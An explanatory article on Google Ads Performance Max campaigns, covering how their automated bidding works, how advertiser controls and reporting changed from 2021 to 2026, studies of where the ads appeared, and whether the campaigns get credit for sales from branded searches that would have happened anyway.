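# Google Ads Performance Max: automated campaigns and advertisers' control

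## What is Performance Max, and what does an advertiser hand over to it?

Performance Max is a type of campaign in Google Ads, Google's service for buying advertising. The advertiser chooses a goal, such as online sales, sets a budget and supplies text, pictures and videos. Google's machine-learning software then decides whom to reach and where on Google's services, assembles the ads and sets the bid for each showing. Google therefore buys advertising space on the advertiser's behalf while also selling that space. Since Google opened the product to all advertisers in November 2021, advertisers have argued about how well they can see, control and check what the software does with their money.

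### The keyword campaign

In a keyword Search campaign, which predates Performance Max, an online boot shop lists keywords, the words and phrases on which it wants its ads to appear. It writes the ad and picks the landing page, the page of its site that opens when someone clicks. It also sets a bid, the most it will pay for a click. If searches for "boot repairs" bring visitors who never buy, the shop can make that phrase a negative keyword, which stops its ads from showing for that term.

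Every search then sets off an auction. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google's software finds the ads whose keywords match the phrase closely enough, then removes low-quality ads and ineligible ones, such as those aimed at another country. It orders the rest by Ad Rank, a score based on the bid, the quality of the ad and landing page, the context of the search and a few other factors. A better ad can therefore beat one with a higher bid, and Google notes that the winning advertiser often pays less than it bid.

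Well before Performance Max, advertisers could use auto-bidding, software that sets the bid in each auction to meet a goal within limits the advertiser states. Early versions bought as many clicks as a daily budget allowed, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024). Later versions aim for conversions, which are actions the advertiser has told Google to count, such as a purchase, a lead (an enquiry from a possible customer) or a store visit. Google calls its conversion-seeking version Smart Bidding and also offers it in keyword campaigns. Advertisers who already used Smart Bidding gave up no further control over bids by moving to Performance Max, but they did give up the keyword list, the choice of channel (a Google surface on which ads run, such as Search, YouTube or Gmail) and much of their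 control over the ad itself.

### From test to replacement

Google announced Performance Max in October 2020 as an early test. The company already sold fully automated campaigns to app makers, retailers and businesses with physical premises, and it wanted one product for every kind of advertiser across all its channels. In May 2021 it widened the test to thousands more advertisers, but only those who wanted leads, or online sales without a product feed, the data file in which a retailer lists its goods (Google, 2021).

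Google opened Performance Max to all advertisers on 2 November 2021. In *Performance Max campaigns launch to all advertisers*, Indacochea (2021), a product director at Google, named six channels: YouTube, Display (ads on websites and apps), Search, Discover (Google's feed of recommended articles), Gmail and Maps. Indacochea also claimed an average gain of 13% in conversions and announced that Performance Max would absorb two older products, Smart Shopping campaigns for retailers and Local campaigns for businesses with stores.

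In January, *Get ready for Smart Shopping and Local campaign upgrades* (Indacochea, 2022) set out the timetable. Retailers could convert their Smart Shopping campaigns with a one-click tool from April 2022, and stores could convert their Local campaigns from June. Google would convert the remaining campaigns between July and the end of September. It kept roughly to that plan. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Automatic Upgrades To Performance Max For Local Campaigns* (2022) reported that automatic conversion of Local campaigns was starting in late August. Once Google had converted an advertiser's campaigns, the advertiser could no longer create new ones of the old type. Keyword campaigns and the other types stayed available, so nobody had to use Performance Max, but many retailers ended up in it without choosing it.

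### One ad, from input to display

Suppose the boot shop now sets up a Performance Max campaign. It first chooses one of the three objectives that Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* lists for this campaign type: sales, leads, or local store visits and promotions. The shop chooses which conversions to count and can give each a value, so that a $200 pair of boots counts for more than a $5 pair of laces. It also sets an average daily budget and a bidding strategy.

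An asset group is the set of texts, images, videos and web addresses from which Performance Max assembles ads. A campaign can have several, such as one for hiking boots and one for children's boots. Performance Max can combine any assets in the same group, according to Google's *How asset groups work*, so the advertiser has to write headlines that make sense beside every image in the group. A retailer with a product feed can leave out the assets, but Google recommends supplying them so that ads can run on every channel.

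The shop can also give Google two kinds of hints. An audience signal identifies people who are likely to convert, such as past customers or recent visitors to the site, but does not restrict who sees the ads. Search themes are words and phrases that customers are likely to type, and the shop can enter up to 50 per asset group. Google's *Use search themes with your Performance Max campaign* describes them as "optional and additive", meaning the software may still buy ads on any other search it expects to do well.

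When somebody searches for "waterproof winter boots", the campaign has no keyword to match against. Instead, the software reads the shop's website, feed and campaign material and infers which searches suit them, a method Google calls "keywordless targeting". If the shop also runs a keyword campaign with exactly that phrase as an exact-match keyword, the keyword campaign normally takes priority, though Performance Max may step in if, for instance, the keyword campaign is short of budget. Search themes have the same priority as phrase-match and broad-match keywords, which are looser and also match related searches.

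If Performance Max enters the auction, the software estimates how likely this person is to buy and uses the estimate to set a bid. The inputs listed in Google's *About Smart Bidding* include the device, city, time, day of the week, browser, language setting, search text and whether the person has visited the shop's site before. If the bid wins, the software fills the space with a headline and description from the asset group, or with text it has generated. An hour later, it may bid for a slot on YouTube and show the shop's video there, or place a picture and a headline in Gmail.

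Performance Max chooses channels by the same calculation. It pursues the target for the campaign as a whole rather than on each channel separately, according to Google's *Troubleshoot performance fluctuations and changes in Performance Max campaigns*. After a large change of settings, it may therefore move money to Discover even though Discover's own return looks worse than that of other channels. This can be a sound choice, because spending should depend on the cost of the next conversion, and a channel with an excellent average return may have no cheap conversions left.

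Last, a piece of tracking code on the shop's website, called the tag, sends Google a record of each purchase. Google's software credits the purchase to an ad and uses the record in later predictions. The person doesn't always have to click the ad. Google counts ten seconds of viewing a video ad as an engagement, so someone who watches that long, never clicks, and orders boots on the website two days later is recorded as a conversion. These records are the software's only measure of success, so if a business counts every visit to its contact page as a lead, Performance Max will spend the budget on getting visits to that page.

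### What the advertiser keeps

The table sets the traditional campaign beside the new one.

| Decision | Keyword campaign with manual bids | Performance Max |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and conversions to count | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Budget | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Bid in each auction | Advertiser | Google's software, with an optional target |
| Searches on which ads run | Advertiser, through keywords | Google's software, with search themes as hints and negative keywords as limits |
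| Channel | Search | Google's software |
| Ad | Advertiser | Google's software, from the advertiser's assets and generated ones |
| Landing page | Advertiser | Advertiser, unless Google's software substitutes another page |

The advertiser also still sets locations, languages and the hours at which ads run.

Advertisers can turn off three automated features in Performance Max, namely generated text, final URL expansion and generated video. Generated text, which adds headlines and descriptions based on the landing page and existing ads, is on by default, but an advertiser can untick it at setup or later, according to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*. Final URL expansion lets the software send a visitor to a different page of the site from the one the advertiser named, if that page seems to fit the search better, and write a headline to match. Google (2021) advised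 advertisers to leave this on because it finds searches that their keyword campaigns miss. An advertiser can turn off generated video for the campaign or delete individual items, according to Google's *About advanced reporting and controls for creative video automation in Performance Max*. Generated videos are worth reviewing because Google warns that one may feature one product while the click leads to another.

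*Google Ads Performance Max Help Document Updated* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google rewrote much of its main help page on Performance Max at the end of August 2026. The new version groups five campaign-level controls: keywordless targeting, Final URL expansion, search themes, negative keywords and brand exclusions. A brand exclusion stops Performance Max from showing ads on searches for a listed brand. Google describes search themes and Final URL expansion as guidance, and negative keywords and brand exclusions as firm boundaries. It added some of these boundaries only years after the launch. None of the five controls lets advertisers choose the channels their ads run on, and Google recommends Performance Max to advertisers who do not intend to restrict where their ads appear.

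### Bidding strategies and the textbook model

An advertiser chooses between two bidding strategies. Maximize conversions aims for the most conversions and counts them all equally. Maximize conversion value aims for the highest total value, so it suits a shop whose sales vary in value, such as one that sells both boots and laces. Unless the advertiser sets a target, both strategies try to spend the whole budget. According to Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding*, an advertiser who has been spending much less than the budget may see spending rise sharply after switching to Maximize conversions.

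Each strategy takes an optional target. Target CPA (target cost per action) is the average amount the advertiser wants to pay for each conversion. Target ROAS (target return on ad spend) is the conversion value the advertiser wants for each unit of money spent. For example, a target of 400% means four dollars of sales for every dollar of advertising. In June 2026, Google (2026) began labeling the versions with targets as separate strategies, "Target CPA" and "Target ROAS", and said the relabeling did not change the bidding.

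Google has not disclosed the code that sets the bids. There is, however, a standard textbook model of auto-bidding, which Aggarwal and colleagues set out and from which the real software may well depart. Number the auctions *j*. Let $v_j$ be the predicted number of conversions from winning auction *j* (usually a small fraction, such as 0.02), $p_j$ the price of winning it, and $x_j$ equal to 1 if the software buys it and 0 if not. With a budget *B* and a target CPA of *T*, the problem is

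$$\max \sum_j v_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j x_j \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j p_j x_j \le T \sum_j v_j x_j .$$

The goal is to get as many expected conversions as possible without spending more than the budget or more than the target CPA times the number of conversions. For a target ROAS, $v_j$ becomes expected conversion value, and total value must be at least the target times total spend.

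The solution is a simple bidding rule. Write $\alpha_B$ for the extra conversions that one more dollar of budget would bring, and $\alpha_T$ for the extra conversions from one more dollar of room under the target. Either is zero when its limit does not bite. Winning auction *j* brings $v_j$ conversions, uses up $p_j$ of the budget and changes the room under the target by $T v_j - p_j$. The purchase is worth making as long as $v_j + \alpha_T (T v_j - p_j) - \alpha_B p_j$ is not negative. Solving for the highest acceptable price gives the bid:

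$$b_j = \frac{1 + \alpha_T T}{\alpha_T + \alpha_B}\, v_j .$$

So the bid is proportional to the predicted chance of a conversion, and a person twice as likely to buy attracts twice the bid. Nobody knows the two multipliers in advance, but software can estimate them from past data and correct them as it goes, bidding lower when spending runs ahead of the budget and higher when it falls behind. The rule is optimal only in a "truthful" auction, where a bidder gains nothing by bidding less than the value. If winners pay exactly what they bid, the best bid depends on the value in a more complicated way.

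The target in this model limits the average cost per conversion, not the cost of any single one. Google explains in *About Target CPA bidding* that its own targets work the same way, so some conversions may cost more than the target and some less. Suppose the boot shop sets a target of $10, and the market offers ten sales at $4 each, ten at $10 and ten at $16. All thirty cost $300, which is $10 on average, so the software should buy them all, including the ten at $16. If the shop earns $12 on a pair of boots before advertising, it loses $4 on each of those ten. It would have made $100 by stopping at twenty sales, but it makes $60 with thirty. A target of $7 would have stopped the buying at twenty. The software followed the shop's instructions, since the shop asked for conversions and never told it how much profit a sale brings. Aggarwal and colleagues treat maximizing value minus payment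 as a separate objective, and note that advertisers can find it difficult to express their values in money.

Averaging over a large pool also has an advantage. In *Multi-channel Autobidding with Budget and ROI Constraints*, Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues (2023) studied an advertiser who buys through several ad platforms and can set only a budget and a return target on each. They proved that an advertiser who adjusts only the targets can get arbitrarily fewer conversions than one pooled optimization would deliver, though well-chosen budgets for each platform can close the gap. Performance Max pools across Google's own channels, so the advertiser doesn't have to find those budgets.

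If the boot shop has only $140 to spend, the model buys the twenty cheapest sales at an average of $7, below the $10 target. Google's software used to behave much like this, "internally lowering bids", as Google put it, when budgets ran short. That changed on 17 August 2026. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign short of budget that has a target CPA of $10 but has been paying $5. It will now deliver closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. The change affects Performance Max, among other campaign types, and may also shift its spending between channels.

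Google says in *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that it made the change because the old behavior gave unpredictable results whenever an advertiser altered the budget. It adds that the change does not directly raise spending. But if spending stays the same and the cost per conversion doubles, the number of conversions halves. The target is then no longer a ceiling, as it is in the textbook problem, but something closer to a cost per conversion that the software aims for. From 6 July, Google gave advertisers a tool for resetting their targets but did not change the targets itself, so an old, generous target that had not raised costs while the budget was tight could suddenly do so. Advertisers can instead drop the target and go back to maximizing conversions within the budget, but their cost per conversion will then change whenever the budget does.

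### Why it needs conversions

Everything above depends on $v_j$, the predicted chance of a conversion, and predictions need examples. Smart Bidding can draw on data from the advertiser's other campaigns when a campaign is new, but the campaign's own record still matters. By November 2026 Google was telling advertisers that Performance Max needs at least 15 conversions over 30 days for stable performance.

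Rijo (2026), in *Google ties consistent PMax spend to 15 conversions every 30 days*, points out that the 15 conversions are a condition for consistent spending, not for running a campaign. Google does not say it will pause or restrict a campaign that falls short, and it does not specify which conversions count towards the 15. For a business whose leads cost $100 each, the guidance implies spending about $1,500 a month.

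Fifteen conversions a month is a low threshold statistically. If conversions arrive independently, a campaign that averages 15 a month will record between 11 and 19 in about three months out of four. With steady spending of $150 a month, its cost per conversion in those months would range from about $8 to $14 by chance alone. Google recommends judging Smart Bidding over periods with at least 30 conversions, or 50 for a target ROAS.

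Conversions can reach Google's reports up to 90 days after the click, according to Google's *Performance Max campaign performance fluctuations*, so results for the latest weeks tend to look worse than they will turn out to be. A broken tracking tag does more damage than a delay. If the shop's website stops reporting purchases, the software cannot distinguish a tracking fault from a collapse in sales, and it may cut back the ads even if boot sales haven't changed.

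## What can advertisers see and control, and where have their ads appeared?

For more than three years after the launch, advertisers whose Performance Max results got worse had few ways to find out why. The channel performance report, which breaks down cost and conversions by channel, has no data from before 6 June 2025, according to Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max*, though some ad buyers could see a total for YouTube earlier. The search terms report, which lists what people typed before an ad appeared, did not reach all Performance Max campaigns until 2025. A placement report existed by 2023, but it still shows only impressions (the number of times an ad appeared), not cost or sales.

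Suppose the boot shop normally spends $800 a month on Search, which brings 80 sales, and $200 on YouTube, which brings 20. One month it gets only 80 sales in total. The software may have started buying ads on searches for "boot repairs", so that the $800 spent on Search brings only 60 sales. Or it may have moved $200 from Search to YouTube without gaining any sales there, while Search brings 60 sales for $600, still $10 each. Either way, the shop sees only that it spent $1,000 and made 80 sales. It needs a negative keyword in the first case, and a better video or less spending on YouTube in the second. Trying one remedy after another is slow, because Google advises waiting a week or two after any large change.

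The controls that Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, listed in 2023 included brand exclusions, account-wide negative keywords, and lists of sites and videos to avoid, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google responds to PMax and brand safety concerns*. Account-wide negative keywords also apply to an advertiser's other campaigns. If the boot shop also sold repairs through a keyword campaign, it could not block "boot repairs" in Performance Max without blocking it there too. Advertisers also could not switch off a channel.

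### Ads on children's videos

Marvin was responding to a dispute about where the ads appeared. YouTube labels some videos "made for kids", based on the uploader's declaration and its own software. Google allows only non-personalized ads on these videos, because US law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had broken that law, and YouTube's chief executive promised to stop personalized ads on children's content.

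Adalytics, an advertising research firm, challenged that promise in August 2023. Its study *Are YouTube Advertisers Inadvertently Harvesting Data From Millions of Children?* drew on placement reports that ad buyers supplied from their YouTube campaigns. The reports listed 979,409 YouTube channels, and YouTube's data service marked 8,269 of them as made for kids.

Adalytics then compared spending on those children's channels with spending on viewers for whom Google reported no interests or no demographic details. In its hypothetical example, a campaign spends $1,250 on children's channels, $500 on viewers with unknown demographics and $475 on viewers in no audience group. Even if all those unidentified viewers were watching children's channels, the remaining $275 must have gone to identified viewers there. Adalytics found a similar surplus in each set of real campaigns it analyzed, and concluded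 that YouTube was personalizing ads on children's content.

The method could not work for Performance Max, because buyers had no breakdown of its spending by YouTube channel or video. Adalytics instead watched children's videos and examined the links behind the ads. Advertisers often include a campaign's name in its links so that they can trace visitors, and Adalytics found 24 ads whose links contained "pmax", "Performance Max" or something similar. An ad for Intuit's accounting software appeared before a two-hour collection of nursery rhymes, and one for Caterpillar, which makes construction equipment, appeared on a children's cartoon. Other ads were for a bank's credit card, solar panels and a tool for researching investments.

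Advertisers choose these labels themselves, so any one of them could be wrong, but 24 advertisers are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The examples are good evidence that Performance Max placed ads on children's videos, but they don't show how often it did so or what the advertisers paid. They also aren't evidence that the ads were personalized. Whenever Adalytics opened YouTube's explanation of why an ad had appeared on a children's channel, YouTube described the ad as not personalized.

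Google rejected the study. In AdExchanger's *Google's Dan Taylor Responds To Calls For More Transparency*, Taylor, a Google vice president, said that a YouTube channel labeled as made for kids can also contain other videos. He said that an audience label such as "boating enthusiast" can come from the subject of a video rather than from data about the viewer. He also said that parents often watch with their children, so a car ad may reach a buyer.

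The first two points seriously weaken the subtraction argument, which depends on treating each YouTube channel as a whole and each audience label as a fact about a person. They don't affect the Performance Max examples, which Adalytics found on particular children's videos. Taylor's third point might justify some of those placements, but an advertiser could not check whether it did. Taylor had nothing new to announce when asked about more transparency in Performance Max.

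Adalytics' *Is there evidence of behaviorally targeted / “personalized” ads serving* describes a follow-up test of ordinary YouTube campaigns, not Performance Max. Four buyers each picked several hundred children's channels and aimed their ads at groups such as "Business Travelers". In Google's reports, every impression appeared on a children's channel and was assigned to an audience group. At most 2% of impressions went to people Google had identified as parents. This is only weak evidence that parents weren't watching too, because Google did not know whether many of the other viewers were parents. The audience labels could still have come from the videos' subjects.

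One result bears on Google's advice to Performance Max users. Taylor had said that advertisers could avoid children's videos by excluding "content suitable for families", an account setting that also covers Performance Max. One of the four buyers had turned on that exclusion, yet the campaign still ran on children's channels. It was impossible to tell from the buyer's report whether the exclusion had failed or the ads had appeared only on other videos from the same creators.

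An email from IPG Mediabrands, which manages about $40 billion of advertising, raised the same difficulty. The email, which Business Insider obtained, recommended that clients "temporarily pause PMAX" until buyers had tested Google's controls on other campaign types, where they could see the placements. In a statement to Search Engine Land, IPG said it had withdrawn the email, a first draft meant for its own staff that it had neither approved nor sent to clients. The email therefore doesn't show that IPG's clients stopped using the product.

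### Ads on search partner sites

Search partners are non-Google sites that show Google search ads, ranging from large search services to small sites with a Google search box. In 2023, advertisers could opt a keyword campaign out of all search partners by unticking a box, but they could not do this for a Performance Max campaign. For either type of campaign, they could not get a list of the partner sites where their ads had appeared.

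A large American company asked Adalytics to investigate the network after finding its search ads on sites including Breitbart, a far-right news site that the company said it had blocked for years. Adalytics published the resulting study, *Does a lack of transparency create brand safety concerns for search advertisers?*, in November 2023. It searched public archives of web pages for the code of Programmable Search Engine, a free Google tool that adds a search box to a website. It found the code on 51,280 sites, of which 36,612 had apparently carried search ads at some time. Researchers then visited some of the sites, ran searches and recorded the ads.

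Among the 36,612 sites, Adalytics counted 390 that appeared to be pornographic and at least 197 with Iranian web addresses. Google had removed over 1,000 search results for copyright infringement from each of more than 2,200 sites. Four sites belonged to organizations on a US Treasury sanctions list, including an Iranian steel company. These are counts of sites, not ads. More than half of the 36,612 sites were parked domains, which are web addresses with little on them but links and ads.

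Adalytics again used labels in the links to identify Performance Max. It found apparent Performance Max ads for Disney, Tesco and Bloomberg on pornographic sites, and for the National Basketball Association on an Iranian site. In another case, clicking anywhere on a pornographic site opened a second tab, where a script had already run a search for "the economist subscription student discount". Ads for *The Economist* appeared in the results, with a Performance Max label in their links. Bidding software could mistake this automated search for one by a reader about to subscribe.

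Advertisers pay for search ads when someone clicks, so an ad on a sanctioned company's site does not prove that any money reached the company. Adalytics acknowledged this and did not allege that anyone had broken sanctions law. Google told the German broadcaster DW that, based on the limited information it had, it had shared no advertising revenue with sanctioned entities (*Google accused of placing ads on sanctioned web pages*, 2023). Some advertisers objected to the association even if they had paid nothing. BMW, whose ads Adalytics had seen on Breitbart, told DW it was investigating.

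Google disputed the scale in a fuller reply, *Understanding ads serving & reporting on the Search Partner Network*. It said that sites using the free search tool accounted for less than 1% of impressions on the partner network in October 2023, and that about 90% came from the top 100 sites and apps, including YouTube. Google also accused Adalytics of deliberately generating its screenshots and of modifying them. Google acted against some of the 30 sites that Adalytics named as breaking the rules, and put their share of partner impressions at 0.002%.

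Both sets of figures can be right, since tens of thousands of little-visited sites can add up to a tiny share of the traffic. Google's figures, which came from its own records, are the better guide to how often an average advertiser had this problem. But the 0.002% covers only sites that Adalytics had named and Google then penalized, so it isn't an estimate of all the unsuitable sites in the network. Advertisers also couldn't look up their own share. Google pointed out that Performance Max users could contact support to exclude individual partner sites, but they had no list of sites to choose from.

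In a separate sample of more than $1 billion of search advertising, Adalytics found that search partners and an option that extends search ads to Display received 6.7% of the spending but 47.7% of the impressions. The sample wasn't representative, and individual campaigns spent anywhere from nothing to more than 85% of their money on partners. Ebiquity, an advertising auditor, told Adalytics that it had for years advised clients to avoid the search partner network because nobody could independently review the sites.

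### The changes of 2024

After the study, Google let Performance Max users opt out of search partners, but only until 1 March 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google unveils major Search Partner Network update as it removes opt-out option* reports that Google replaced the opt-out on 4 March by adding partner sites to the Performance Max placement report and applying advertisers' account-wide site exclusions to search partners as well as to YouTube and Display.

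Advertisers can therefore no longer avoid every partner site in advance, but they can now block particular sites. They generally find an unsuitable site in the report only after their ad has appeared there. Buyers in the children's video study had already complained about this kind of blocking, comparing it to whack-a-mole because new channels kept appearing after they had blocked the old ones.

The placement report also has gaps, which Google describes in *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns*. Site owners can hide a site's name from advertisers, and the report then lists the site as anonymous. Google combines Gmail, Discover and some YouTube formats into a single entry, and leaves out its own search results. If someone deletes a YouTube video or makes it private after the ad has run, the entry reads "Video no longer available". Google tells advertisers to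 use the report for brand safety, not for judging performance.

Even so, Performance Max advertisers, who usually see less than keyword advertisers, now see more about partner sites. On its help page about search ads, Google still says it won't name the partner sites where an ad appeared "unless you are running a Performance Max campaign". Keyword advertisers can leave the partner network with one click, but they can't see which of its sites showed their ads. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Performance Max Channel Report Definitions Coming To Search & Shopping*, reports that Google plans to extend the channel definitions used for Performance Max to standard Search and Shopping reports in 2027. Those definitions separate search partners from Google Search but don't identify individual sites.

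### Search terms, channels and caps

Google addressed several of the older complaints in 2025. Early that year it made negative keywords available in all Performance Max campaigns, so the boot shop could block "boot repairs" in one campaign and keep it in another. Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025), published on 7 August, announced lists of negative keywords that an advertiser can apply to several campaigns at once. A seller of luxury goods could use one to block "cheap" and "bargain" everywhere. Negative keywords work only on Search and Shopping ads. To keep its video off a YouTube clip about mending boots, the boot shop needs a separate account-wide list of topics or placements to avoid.

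Google confirmed in the same announcement that all Performance Max campaigns now had search terms reporting, which makes negative keywords much more useful. The shop can find an expensive, irrelevant search and block it, as it would in a keyword campaign. Google also finished rolling out controls over devices and age groups, and began testing one for gender. It let advertisers see and remove the text and other assets that Final URL expansion had produced.

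The channel performance report was still in testing in August 2025, and Google later extended it to all campaigns. It shows impressions, clicks, cost, conversions and conversion value for each of the six original channels and for search partners, which Google counts as a seventh. For the boot shop's bad month, the report would show whether the cost per sale had risen from $10 to $13.33 on Search or from $10 to $20 on YouTube. The shop can also break down conversions by how people interacted with the ad, which shows how many of its YouTube sales came from people who watched without clicking.

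These figures are averages for whole channels. The shop can't use them to work out what its next sale on YouTube would cost or, without a lift test, whether the ads caused the sales. It also can't combine the channel report with the placement report to find out what it spent on a particular site. It can see its total spending on search partners and how many impressions each named site received, but it pays for ads on partner sites by the click, so a site with many impressions may have cost nothing.

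At first, advertisers could see a channel's results but not change its budget. In spring 2026 Google was still telling them that they could not directly control how much they spent on each channel. Advertisers who disliked a channel could supply assets better suited to the others, improve their audience signals, exclude some content or run a separate Search campaign.

Google then began to loosen this rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* describes an early test in 2026 of a slider that lets advertisers raise or lower each channel's priority. Advertisers can use it to express a preference but not to set a budget. Google warns beside the slider that moving it will affect performance, because the software already seeks the most conversions across all channels. The warning makes sense if an advertiser values every recorded conversion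 equally. But if the advertiser has found that leads from one channel rarely become customers, lowering that channel's priority may help the business even though total reported conversions fall.

Channel caps go further. *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%* (Rijo, October 2026) reports Marvin's announcement that advertisers could use them to set search partner spending to 0%. The announcement came more than two and a half years after Google withdrew the temporary opt-out. Marvin wrote that the caps worked from launch through the Google Ads API, which lets an advertiser's own software manage its campaigns, while Google's help page still described them as coming soon. Google calls the cap "best effort", so a limit of zero may still let some spending through.

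## Does Performance Max create new sales or take credit for branded searches?

Many advertisers suspect that Performance Max owes much of its reported success to branded searches, which contain the advertiser's own name or product names, and that few of those sales are incremental, meaning they would not have happened without the ad. Someone who searches for a boot shop by name has often already decided to buy there. If that person clicks a Performance Max ad above the results and buys boots, Google records a conversion, even though the person might have clicked the shop's unpaid link and bought the same boots. An advertiser may therefore know which searches and channels its money went to and still not know whether the ads gained it any sales.

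### Why the software buys branded searches

People who search for a shop by name are likely to buy, so auto-bidding software bids high for them. The clicks also tend to be cheap if few rivals bid on the name. The bids don't account for buyers who would have come anyway. Haus' *When Is Branded Search Worth the Investment?* (2025), a report from a company that sells advertising experiments, warns that Google may bid more for existing customers because they convert more often.

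Suppose the boot shop sets a target CPA of $40, and 100 branded sales are available at $10 each and 75 other sales at $80 each. Together the 175 sales cost $7,000, an average of $40 each, so the software can buy them all. Because the target limits only the average, the cheap branded sales allow the software to pay $80 for each of the others.

If 90 of the branded buyers would have bought anyway, and all the other sales are incremental, the shop has gained 85 sales at about $82 each. With earnings of $50 per pair of boots before advertising, Google's figures imply a profit of $1,750, but the campaign has lost $2,750. The ten incremental branded sales cost $100 each, more than the others, although the reports show branded sales costing one-eighth as much.

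Lowering the target would not help. At $24, the software could keep all 100 branded sales but only 25 of the others. Spending would fall to $3,000, and the shop would gain 35 incremental sales at about $86 each. The software drops the most expensive sales first, and in this example those are the ones the ads caused.

### Which campaign shows the ad

Cannibalization means Performance Max takes traffic or credit that would otherwise have gone to the advertiser's other campaigns or unpaid search results. Many advertisers run a separate keyword campaign on their own name so they can see and limit what they spend on branded searches. Google's priority rules determine whether that campaign keeps its traffic.

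Google gives first priority to an exact-match keyword that is identical to the search. Phrase-match keywords, broad-match keywords and Performance Max search themes that are identical to the search come next. If nothing is identical, Google's software selects the most relevant ad groups from the keyword campaigns, then uses Ad Rank to choose between those and Performance Max. Google corrects the spelling of a search before checking for an identical match, but it doesn't count plurals or synonyms as identical.

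If a shop called Fernhill Boots uses its name as an exact-match keyword, its keyword campaign has priority over Performance Max when someone misspells the name as "fernhil boots". It doesn't have priority when someone types "fernhill boots sale", so Performance Max may show the ad. Google's Ginny Marvin wrote that Performance Max "isn't 'favored' over Search", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads* (2023).

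A keyword campaign can lose its priority over Performance Max if its budget is too small, if it does not cover the searcher's location, or if Google has disapproved its ads. The priority rules don't apply to Shopping ads, so Performance Max can show a picture of boots and a price beside the shop's own text ad. The rules also may not apply to searches that involve Google's AI Mode, AI Overviews or image search, because Google does not treat those searches as identical to any keyword.

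### What overlap can and can't prove

In *Is Performance Max Cannibalizing Your Search Campaigns?*, Vallaeys, the head of the ad-management software company Optmyzr, examined 503 accounts in February 2025 for overlap between Performance Max and Search campaigns. In 91.45% of them, Performance Max had shown an ad on a search whose wording exactly matched a keyword in one of the advertiser's Search campaigns. The overlap affected 56.29% of the Search campaigns and occurred even with exact-match keywords.

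Vallaeys then compared how the two campaign types performed where they overlapped, and treated any difference under 10% as insignificant.

| Measure | Search better | Performance Max better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of impressions that led to a click | 28.37% | 15.98% | 55.65% |
| Share of clicks that led to a conversion | 18.91% | 6.17% | 74.92% |

Search did better than Performance Max more often than the reverse, but in most cases the two did about equally well. Vallaeys could not compare costs because Google did not report them for Performance Max search terms at the time.

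Vallaeys acknowledges that the study did not check whether the Search campaigns were eligible to show an ad, which is a serious gap. If the boot shop's keyword campaign had used up its budget by 3 p.m., a Performance Max ad at 4 p.m. would follow Google's rules and take nothing from the keyword campaign. The gap also makes the performance figures hard to interpret, since the two campaigns may have reached people at different times or in different places.

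The 91% figure is also high partly because it counts any account with even one shared search. Search Engine Land's *Performance Max vs. Search campaigns* describes how Adalysis, another maker of campaign software, studied more than 3,300 campaigns outside retail. Adalysis found that 67% of Performance Max campaigns overlapped with the advertiser's keywords, but only 2.8% of search terms did.

*Performance Max vs. Search*, a study by the advertising agency Adwservice of one Ukrainian retailer in early 2026, found that 82% to 84% of the clicks Performance Max got from searches were on terms that also appeared in the Search campaigns. Adwservice argues that the campaigns can't have been taking each other's traffic, because this share barely changed over four months. But the share would be just as stable if Performance Max took the same portion of the traffic every month.

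Even a perfect measure of overlap would not show whether the shop had lost anything. Suppose Performance Max shows an ad to someone who searches for "fernhill boots", and the person buys a pair. If the keyword campaign would have made the same sale, Performance Max gets the credit, and the shop loses at most the difference in click price. If the buyer would have used the unpaid link, the shop has paid for a sale it could have had for free. But if a rival's ad would have drawn the buyer away, the sale is incremental. A shop with no keyword campaign has no overlap, but Performance Max may still be taking credit for customers who would have come through the unpaid link.

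### Experiments on branded ads

Telling these cases apart requires withholding the ads and measuring what happens to sales. eBay did this before Performance Max existed, in a series of large field experiments reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015). In these experiments, ads on eBay's own brand name had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay suspended them, most of the lost traffic arrived through unpaid results instead. Ordinary estimates of return had been far too high because many of the people who click on search ads already intend to buy.

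eBay was an exceptionally well-known name, however, and later studies found larger effects. According to *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025), researchers who ran a similar experiment at Edmunds.com, a car-shopping site, found that unpaid results recovered less than half of the lost traffic.

Competition accounts for some of the variation. *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, which used data from Bing, found that rivals took 1% to 2% of a brand's traffic when the brand's own ad was in the top position, and 6% to 15% when it was not. Few of those clicks led to an immediate purchase, so the brand lost a smaller share of sales than of visits.

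Newer tests by Haus support the same conclusion. When at least three competitors advertised on a brand's name and together had more than half the ad impressions, 82% of brands measured a significant sales gain from branded text ads, compared with 35% of brands with little competition. Haus used a loose standard for "significant", requiring only an 80% probability that the effect was above zero.

Haus also found that the ratio of incremental sales to sales reported by Google was 0.37 for brands with strong competition and 0.09 for those with little. The second figure is close to the boot shop example, in which 10 of 100 branded sales were incremental. The campaigns Haus studied contained only branded text ads, whereas Performance Max mixes branded searches with everything else it buys.

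### Tests of Performance Max itself

The 13% gain Indacochea claimed at the launch was in "total incremental conversions at a similar cost per action". The only explanation of the method was a footnote reading "Google Data, Global, Ads, July - September 2021". Google did not say how many advertisers it studied, how it chose them or what it compared them with.

Frank (2023), *New ways to multiply your results with Performance Max*, raised the figure to more than 18%, again with only a one-line footnote, and claimed "more conversions" rather than incremental ones. Without a description of the method, nobody outside Google can tell whether the advertisers made more sales or their ads got credit for more of the same sales. Getting 13% more conversions at a similar cost each also means spending about 13% more, and advertisers might have got some of the gain by spending that extra money on their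 old campaigns.

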